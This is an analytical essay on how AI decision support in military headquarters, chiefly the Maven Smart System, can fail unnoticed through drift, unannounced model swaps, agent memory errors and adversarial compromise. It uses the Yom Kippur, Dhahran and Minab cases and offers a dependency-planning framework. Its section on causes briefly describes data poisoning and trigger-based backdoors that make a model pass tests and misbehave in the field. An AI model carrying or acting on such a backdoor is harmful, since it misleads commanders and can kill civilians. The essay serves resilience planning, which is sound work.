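# Planning for unnoticed failure of AI decision support in military command

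## What AI decision support does in a headquarters and how it fails unnoticed

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to process information and give military commanders or their staffs assessments, ranked targets or options for action. A person still formally makes the decision. The software is part of command and control (C2), which means the exercise of authority over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and systems used to do so. Policymakers have paid less attention to decision support than to autonomous weapons, reasoning that a person still decides whether to fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support.

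The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. US forces use it to combine intelligence, manage targets and work with AI models. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Intelligence analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

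If AI decision support software stops running, everyone in the room will know. But it can also keep producing answers on time and in the right format while those answers get worse or come to serve an enemy. The staff then have no obvious moment to stop trusting it.

### From sensor to commander

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a village road. The fullest public account of what happens to that video is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The paper draws on official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

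The video first joins satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports in a large pool of data. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Many of these data sources use incompatible formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. The platform puts everything on one map, along with what the database already holds about friendly forces and the civilian population.

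Next, a computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, may then analyse the label along with thousands of others. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that such models find patterns in detections over time and help analysts interpret the enemy's intent. The model could, for example, link the launcher to three similar sightings in the past fortnight and draft an assessment that a missile battery is moving into firing positions.

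In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the staff officer now sees the launcher on a ranked target list, where each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). When the officer asks for ways to strike the launcher, an algorithm pairs it with available aircraft and ranks the pairs by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. If the launcher looks ready to move, the officer can ask for options that use only aircraft already in the area. One of these may involve a bomb with a wider blast, and it comes with a new damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the launcher will move against the risk of collateral damage, and the commander decides. Surveillance feeds on the same platform then show the result.

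By the time the commander sees the launcher, it has passed through several layers of processing, each building on the previous layer's output. A wrong label in the yellow box can therefore reach the commander as part of a fluent and well-sourced assessment. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, because analysts still validate what the models find. Rosen and Anderson-Samways answer that the software has already framed the choice before a person is involved. The value of the analyst's check depends largely on whether they have the time and a separate source of information to reject a wrong label that looks right. Checking the result after a strike raises a similar problem. It requires ground truth, meaning what was actually the case, established independently of the system being checked. A strike assessment that comes through the same platform, perhaps with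 the same models labelling the video, is not fully independent.

### The scale of use in 2026

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Other figures are lower. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven had over 50,000 users, and CSIS projected roughly 80,000 from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, now use the platform. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it listed (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June and is authorised for both exercises and missions (Rozouvan,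 *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

The platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to remarks by Stanley in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. It automates tasks of the Command Post Computing Environment, which the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* names as a legacy system. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That is a success, but a headquarters built around 20 people cannot return to a method that needed more than 2,000 just by switching the software off. The old separate screens were slow, but they gave analysts several views that could conflict, and a single fused picture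 can hide those conflicts.

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, was an early test of this arrangement. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and 13,000 in 38 days, according to Stanley. The language model's part in this is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly the first 1,000 targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described Claude's role as closer to that of a chatbot sitting on top of other software, with no connection to weapons.

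Stanley's figures do not support his claim to Congress that Epic Fury had settled whether the system works and that the remaining question was how to scale it. They count targets, users and hours saved, and a system whose recommendations had become worse would produce the same counts. An error rate would show whether the system works, but his statement does not include one.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. These will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense). The commands for the Pacific, Latin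 America and Europe are partners in the project, and Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply technology. The announcement says the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves, but Stanley's office, the CDAO, describes their intended range as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

### Outage, silent degradation and compromise

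A headquarters can lose the use of its AI in three ways, and they call for different precautions.

In an outage, the screen freezes, the link drops or the server returns an error, and the staff know at once that they must work without the system. Silent degradation occurs when the quality of a system's output falls but no alarm is triggered because the system keeps running normally. Compromise occurs when an adversary alters a system, its data or its inputs so that its output serves the adversary.

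To the staff using a system, compromise will often look like silent degradation, since an enemy who can alter the system's output has every reason to keep it running. But the errors may be distributed differently. Ordinary degradation causes errors regardless of who benefits, so a random sample of outputs will include them roughly in proportion to how often they occur. An adversary can confine errors to where they matter, for instance around one air-defence unit on one night, without noticeably changing the average error rate.

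Most computer monitoring will miss both. A typical health check sends the system a request and records whether an answer came back, how long it took, and whether it had the expected format. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains why this fails for AI, using an example from banking. A lender moves into a new group of customers, and the scores its model gives to loan applications fit those customers less and less well. The model still scores every application on time, so availability measures show no fault and a rule that counts minutes of downtime records no breach. Shelby compares this to "grey failure" in distributed systems (networks of cooperating computers), where a component is neither fully working nor fully failed. He argues that this in-between state becomes the normal way for AI to fail.

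Suppose a vision model nominates 1,000 objects a day and labels 950 of them correctly. The enemy then changes its camouflage, and the number of correct labels falls to 800. Wrong nominations quadruple from 50 to 200 a day, but the response time, the error log and the daily total stay the same. At the scale of the Iran campaign, every percentage point of error that staff failed to catch would have meant 130 wrong targets.

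Shelby proposes monitoring other quantities: whether the inputs still resemble those the model was built for, and whether its stated confidence is still accurate, so that items marked 90 per cent certain turn out right about nine times in ten. The organisation also has to decide in advance how far these may slip before it treats the service as failed. This is harder for a headquarters than for a bank, because a lender eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, while a command may not learn for months, if ever, what was in a building it struck.

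### What causes it

Several of the causes are forms of drift, which is change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results a poor guide to present performance. The simplest form is outdated records. A database may still list a building as a barracks years after a school has moved in. This sort of error was at issue in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran. A model that works as designed can still pass the old entry up the chain of command.

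Changes in enemy behaviour can have the same effect even when the data are current, because the model was trained on the old behaviour. If an army that used to move its launchers in convoys starts to move them singly in civilian lorries, the output of a model trained on convoys will wrongly indicate that the launchers have gone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and adds that data about war are scarce. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly warn that models rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against an opponent who fights irregularly.

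An unannounced change of model is a more recent problem. Suppliers update their models often, and a headquarters may find that its assistant no longer flags doubtful sources in its summaries after an overnight update that nobody mentioned. The Pentagon's recent change of models, which was announced, gives some idea of the difficulty. After a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the Iran war in early March. By September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, could say that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October the BBC confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, in a report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono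 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

Michael said of the switch that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found another model, Grok, much faster. Users can see those differences, but Kahn worried that they would miss new kinds of mistakes, because each model fails in its own way and operators learn those failings by trial and error. After a swap, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Swaps are likely to become routine, because the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that when models change this often, testing a system once and then fielding it indefinitely is obsolete.

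AI agents can also carry errors from one task to the next. Many store notes for later use, so an agent that misreads a report and records a bridge as destroyed may plan convoys around it for weeks, basing each new plan on the last. This can happen without anyone tampering with the notes. The mistake may also be hard to find. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge. By May the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through its general AI portal alone, according to Stanley.

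The remaining causes require an enemy or a traitor. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the examples from which a model learns. An adversary might add mislabelled images so that the model mistakes one type of the adversary's air-defence radar for a farm vehicle. A variant makes the model behave normally in tests and misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Michael has raised a similar fear about suppliers, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. He was describing a possibility, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise base their case on experiments with leading models and cite no known instance in the field. An enemy can also feed sensors false inputs without access to the model. Inflatable tanks with heaters inside, for example, can fill a target list while the real tanks move elsewhere. Such deception is much older than AI, which makes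 it the most likely of the hostile causes.

### The planner's task

Planning starts with a list of what the command depends on: which decisions use the AI, which data and which supplier's model it relies on, and what else would fail with it. Shelby builds a planning framework for regulated firms on such a list. The next step is detecting failure. One tool is the known-answer test, in which staff give the system an item with an established correct answer to check that it still performs. Vigilance alone is a weak substitute because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking.

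Detecting a failure is of little use to a command that has no alternative, so the planner then prepares a fallback, which is a way to perform a function when the usual system is unavailable or not trusted. Armed forces often write this down as a PACE plan, which lists the primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means for one function in order of use. A PACE plan written for outages can be inadequate for unnoticed failures, because a corrupted record affects both the primary and the alternate if they draw on the same database. Mission command, the doctrine of stating an operation's purpose and leaving subordinates to decide how to achieve it, reduces how much central information a force needs.

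Someone must also have the authority to order reversion, the switch from the AI system to the fallback, and must know what evidence justifies it. An outage forces the switch, but during silent degradation the commander has to decide whether to give up a system that still appears to work for a method that is certainly slower. Finally, the fallback needs people who can carry it out. Skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, sets in during the months when the AI is working well, so practice has to start before anyone sees a need for it.

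## Three cases in which a command did not know its information was wrong

Commanders relied on failed sources of information long before they had AI. In October 1973 Israel's leaders waited for a warning from listening devices that were off. In February 1991 an American air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming missile. On 28 February 2026, in the Iranian town of Minab, US forces struck a primary school that American records listed as a military site. Only the Iran campaign involved AI decision support, and the AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. The two older failures are still worth close study because official investigators questioned the people involved and established much of what each had known.

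### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Reservists made up two thirds of Israel's battlefield strength, so the country had to call them up before it could meet a full-scale attack. Mobilisation is costly, and the leaders wanted firm evidence before ordering it. They expected to get that evidence from the "special means of collection", secret devices in Egypt that The Forward describes as taps on Arab communication lines.

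Uri Bar-Joseph, a former Israeli defence analyst who teaches at Haifa University, has spent years researching what happened to these devices. The Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War* summarises his account. He says the military leadership regarded the devices as an almost foolproof alarm and would call up the reserves only if the devices picked up evidence of an imminent attack.

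Using the devices risked revealing them to the enemy. From June 1973 Israel therefore ran them only intermittently, with a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Only Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had the authority to activate them.

In late September Egypt announced a military exercise along the Suez Canal for 1 to 7 October, and large convoys began arriving behind its lines every night. The build-up worried the chief of staff, David Elazar. Four or five days before the war he asked Zeira whether the devices were active, and afterwards believed that they were. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also asked. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira told both men that he had activated the devices when he had not.

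Menachem Digli, who ran Military Intelligence's collection department, knew the devices were off and repeatedly asked Zeira for permission to switch them on. Zeira refused. This emerged in testimony to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into Israel's lack of preparedness, and became public when Israel declassified the documents, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Only Zeira could act on Digli's concern, but Elazar and Dayan also depended on Zeira to tell them whether the devices were on. Bar-Joseph's *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013) describes this breakdown in communication as the missing link between the wealth of information Israel had and its failure to mobilise in time.

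The misunderstanding was so damaging because the devices were normally silent, so Elazar could not tell from silence alone whether they had detected no preparations for war or were switched off. To use invented numbers, suppose he put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and thought that working devices would detect nine attacks in ten, with no false alarms. Out of 100 such situations, working devices would stay silent in the 80 without an attack and in 2 of the 20 with one, so silence would lower the chance of an attack to about 2 per cent. If the devices were off, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. If Elazar had thought they were equally likely to be on or off, silence would have lowered his estimate only to about 12 per cent. Much of his reassurance could therefore depend on one answer from Zeira.

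Zeira kept the devices off partly because he feared that activating them too early would expose them, and Israel might then lose them just before it needed them. He was also confident that there would be no war. During an alarm in the spring of 1973 he had judged that Egypt would not attack, and it did not. It emerged only after the war that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had meant to attack in May and had agreed to wait because Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. Zeira's forecast had come true for a reason he did not know about, so it was poor evidence that his judgement would hold in October.

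It is less certain that Zeira deliberately deceived his superiors than that the devices were off. Adam Raz treats this as a question to investigate in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice but the Hands are the Hands of Zeira*, a title which suggests that Dayan shared the responsibility. Raz also asks how likely the devices were to give a warning that would have prevented the surprise. Bar-Joseph holds that the deception was deliberate, but considers Zeira's motives a mystery that nobody is likely to solve fully. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) mentions a psychological study that found that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority, but calls this an incomplete explanation.

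Even if Raz is right to doubt the devices' value, Elazar and Dayan needed to know that the devices were off. They would then have stopped treating the devices' silence as evidence and would have had to judge the Egyptian build-up from their other sources. Protecting a secret source was a defensible reason to leave the devices off, but not to let the people relying on them think they were on.

### Dhahran, February 1991

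A similar failure occurred without deception at Dhahran during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks there and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air-defence unit protecting the Dhahran air base, did not engage the missile. Its superiors believed they had a working defence against Scuds, but the battery had lost the ability to track them days earlier. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

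A Patriot radar first searches widely. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next look and marks out a limited area there, called the range gate. The radar then processes only what is inside the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the range gate away from the missile.

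The system's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To use this count in a prediction, the computer multiplied it by one tenth to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so part of the fraction was lost. GAO's figures match a fraction cut off after 23 binary places. One tenth then becomes 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046, which is too small by about 0.000000095.

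The clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second it counted. There are 36,000 tenths in an hour and 3.6 million in 100 hours:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that this error would shift the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the outcome, because at either speed the shift was about five times what the system could tolerate.

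| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The figures in seconds and metres come from GAO. The percentages scale up a measurement by Israeli forces, who found a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. That happens after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the missile arrived, so for roughly the last 80 it could not have tracked one. A simple availability measure would have counted the battery as available for the whole period.

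The weakness had mattered less in the role the Army designed Patriot for, which was to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, moving after a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, it generally stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. In this case of drift, both changes made the error worse because the shift grows with the target's speed and the system's running time.

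Israeli forces discovered the problem by attaching external data recorders to the Patriots they controlled, and they passed the data to the US Army. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching external ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. In avoiding the risk of an obvious shutdown, they gave up the best means of finding an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

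The Israeli data reached the project office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. Arranging wartime air and ground transport to Dhahran then took ten days. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The crew could have managed without it by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent. But the project office believed the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. Its officials never used the Israeli data to work out when the system would stop tracking, although they needed only simple proportion to see that if eight hours produce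 a shift of 20 per cent, 20 hours produce a shift of 50 per cent.

On 21 February the office did warn users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The message said that a software change was coming, but it did not say how many hours counted as "very long". Alpha Battery's final run must have begun around that day. A crew that read the message just after starting its system could hardly have guessed that the warning would apply to them the next day.

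GAO's account of the cause is unusually well supported, because its staff examined the machine instructions that produced the error and checked the calculations behind the Army's correction. A restart would have given Alpha Battery a chance to intercept the missile. It is less certain that this would have saved the people in the barracks, since a battery that tracks a missile can still fail to shoot it down.

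### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. AP (2026) called this the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late October, so most of the account below comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and they disagree on some points.

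Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials gave a higher total in March of at least 175 dead, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026). Iranian state media later reported 182 dead, comprising 168 children and 14 adults. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to Reuters (2026).

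The building had once been part of a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still had it coded as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's data. It is less clear what the officers thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the command had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the forces had confused the two. A third recalled some initial confusion about why the building was on the list.

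Satellite pictures, however, showed that a fence had gone up between the building and the base from 2013 to 2016, The New York Times found. The watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field and other play areas had appeared on the asphalt. The walls had been painted blue and pink.

The outdated label in the database was probably a more serious fault than the old imagery. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and a careful look at it should still have raised doubts.

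In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, and the information never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. MARS, an automated replacement, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

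After the analyst's warning, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, according to the same report. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A review that only checks that an entry exists and looks complete can do harm, because it gives an old mistake a recent approval date and the next officer has less reason to question it.

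A second warning reached senior commanders who could act on it. According to Common Dreams, CNN reported in July that they had received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The messages were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the sources believed this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

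These alerts probably did not single out the school. Adil Haque, a Rutgers University law professor cited by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If the platform attached the same warning to a large share of the list, commanders had to either re-check hundreds of entries or ignore all the warnings. That does not excuse ignoring them, but it suggests that age warnings are useful only with more information, such as a ranking of sites by how close they are to homes and schools. The analyst's note would have provided the missing detail, because it described what had changed at this particular building.

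Intelligence officers are also supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive. An optional process called target vetting tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for the Iranian list. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and called targeting a moribund career field. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

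Information about the mistake spread slowly even after the strike. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how it had happened. The first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which establish what a strike hit and how badly, were complete within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers, while other commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

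### AI's part in the Minab strike

In March, officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and saw the strike as a common human error of wartime. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Lawfare published an argument that the Defense Department was at fault whether or not AI had been in the kill chain.

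In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA, using outdated maps, had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The mistake arose without any AI, from an old record and a chain of people who each trusted the previous one.

Later accounts give AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg described the findings of the unpublished Pentagon investigation, citing officials familiar with it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that these findings included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October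 David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. In November former officials took a view between these accounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the origin of an error and the failure to catch it are separate matters. Nobody has reported evidence that an AI model invented the military label. The label was in the database, though the building had lost its military function years before the campaign. But if Maven used that label to recommend the building as a target, an officer may have mistaken the recommendation for independent confirmation of the label. Heavy reliance on the software would then have made a human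 error harder to catch.

Speed may have mattered too, but the best-known figure, a thousand targets in 24 hours, is weak evidence for it. Kaine's letter describes the lists as preselected, so officers could have checked the entries long before the first missile launch, rather than in the 86 seconds per target that the figure implies. According to CNN's reporting, the hurry was in preparing the target list, when commanders chose to proceed despite warnings. Those warnings came from software, which makes it harder to argue that careful people were misled by their machines.

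On present evidence, the outdated record and the decision to bypass the warnings explain most of what happened. It is plausible but unproven that AI made the strike more likely. The system's logs could resolve much of the uncertainty, since they might show whether Maven ranked the school using only the old entry, whether the age warning stayed attached when the target moved between programs, and how long each reviewer spent on the target. Without the logs, both sides rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have an interest in protecting the technology or the officers who used it.

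### What the three cases share

In all three cases the command kept getting what it normally got from its system. Zeira went on delivering assessments while the devices were off, Alpha Battery stayed in operation, and Central Command had a full list of targets for the first day. Someone in the command or an ally also had the correct information in time for it to be useful. Passing on or acting on that information would have been a more direct remedy than collecting more intelligence. Israel needed a way for Digli to tell Elazar that the devices were off. The crews at Dhahran needed to be told to restart every eight hours. At Minab, somebody had to connect a 2019 note to a database entry, or refuse to approve a target until someone had dealt with its age warning.

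These cases reflect a selection effect, because inquiries look for people who knew, and a failure that nobody detected may never lead to an inquiry. Hindsight also makes the right warning easy to pick out from the many that came to nothing. A headquarters whose AI model has slowly become worse may have no equivalent of Digli or the Israeli data recorder, because nobody has compared the model's answers with the truth. The headquarters then has to produce the correcting information itself.

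## Listing what the command depends on

A headquarters can only check AI it knows it is using, so planning begins with an inventory. For each staff function, such as nominating targets or routing supply convoys, a planner lists the AI model, data sources, network and supplier it needs. The planner then crosses out each item in turn and records what the staff could still do without it.

British banks already do much of this. Their regulators require them to identify their important services, map the resources behind each one, and set an "impact tolerance", which is the most disruption the service may suffer. In July 2026 Shelby proposed extending these duties to AI. His framework is a useful starting point for a headquarters, although he illustrates it with invented cases and reports no trial.

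### Shelby's framework for banks

A bank begins by listing every AI component behind each important service. Shelby warns that such lists are often incomplete, because AI can be built into a purchased product or a team can add it to a workflow without entering it in the register.

The bank then sorts the components by criticality, which is how badly a component's failure would damage the service, and substitutability, which is how easily the service could continue without it. A component is substitutable if the bank could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the bank could revert to a reduced method, such as manual processing, and stay within its tolerance. It is irreducible if nothing would keep the service going. Combining criticality and substitutability gives the criticality-substitutability matrix, which has four tiers.

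| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it and stop it creeping into critical services |
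| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

A component can change tier while its software stays the same. In one of Shelby's cases, a bank uses a chatbot for customer queries and keeps a contact centre that could take over, which puts the chatbot in Tier 2. If the bank cuts the centre's staff below the number needed to handle the queries, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when it exists on paper but the organisation lacks the staff or skill to carry it out.

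Impact tolerances usually limit how long a service may be offline. Shelby adds a limit on wrong output, and a service that exceeds it switches to the fallback, as it would in an outage. He also asks the bank to add up everything that depends on a single provider. A chatbot, some office tools and a document reader may each be fairly unimportant, but if they all use one company's model, they can all fail at once.

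### What changes for a headquarters

All of these steps carry over to a headquarters, but a bank usually faces thieves, who want it to keep working, and breakdowns, which are not timed to do harm. A military enemy can jam the network, cut the power and alter a database on the night of an attack, so the planner has to cross out items in combination as well as singly. Eight dependencies make 28 pairs, which is too many to rehearse, so it makes sense to start with the groups that one enemy action would remove together.

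A second supplier's model is also less useful to a headquarters than to a bank. It protects against a bad update or a contract dispute, but not against the enemy cutting the link to a data centre that hosts both models. Shelby puts degradable and substitutable components together in Tier 2. A headquarters should separate them, because only a degradable function still works when no model can be reached.

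A bank can stop lending while it repairs a model, but a command under missile attack has to keep making decisions. It may be right to keep using a system that gets one answer in ten wrong if the manual method would miss half the incoming missiles. A headquarters should therefore set its error tolerances according to how well the fallback performs. The finished list also needs protection, since an enemy could use it to choose what to attack, and the staff need a printed copy for when the network is down.

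### A worked example: the target-nomination cell

Suppose a headquarters has a 20-person cell that uses AI to send the commander 100 target nominations a day. These numbers are invented.

| Dependency | What the cell loses without it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Automatic labels on drone video | Analysts watching the most important feeds |
| Language model | Draft assessments and the ranked list | Short assessments and rankings made by hand |
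| Target database | Records of what each site is | A saved copy, out of date from the day it was made |
| Recent imagery | The easiest way to see that a site has changed | Reports from patrols and aircrew |
| Network | Both models, new imagery and the live database | Paper maps, radio and the saved copy |
| Platform supplier | Repairs and updates, and perhaps the shared map | Whatever runs on the cell's own computers |

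The database deserves the most attention, because the manual method depends on it as much as the AI does. A list of only the AI components would leave it out.

The cell's criticality is high, but its tier depends on the commander's plan. Suppose a rehearsal shows that the 20 people can produce 12 nominations a day by hand. The AI is degradable and belongs in Tier 2 if the plan needs 10 a day, but it belongs in Tier 1 if the plan needs 40. Actual manual output may be lower than 12. In the exercises, about 20 people with Maven matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000, a ratio of a hundred to one. If output rises in proportion to staff, 20 people using the 2003 method would produce about one nomination a day.

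Next, the cell sets a maximum record age. If 3 per cent of listed buildings change use each year, the chance that a record is wrong after *t* years is 1 − 0.97^*t*, which is 14 per cent after five years and 26 per cent after ten. To keep it below 1 per cent, the cell has to re-check each building about every four months. Mobile targets need a much shorter limit. If one launcher in ten moves every hour, a six-hour-old position is wrong 47 per cent of the time. The cell should count a record's age from the last time someone established what was at the site, not from the last review of the entry.

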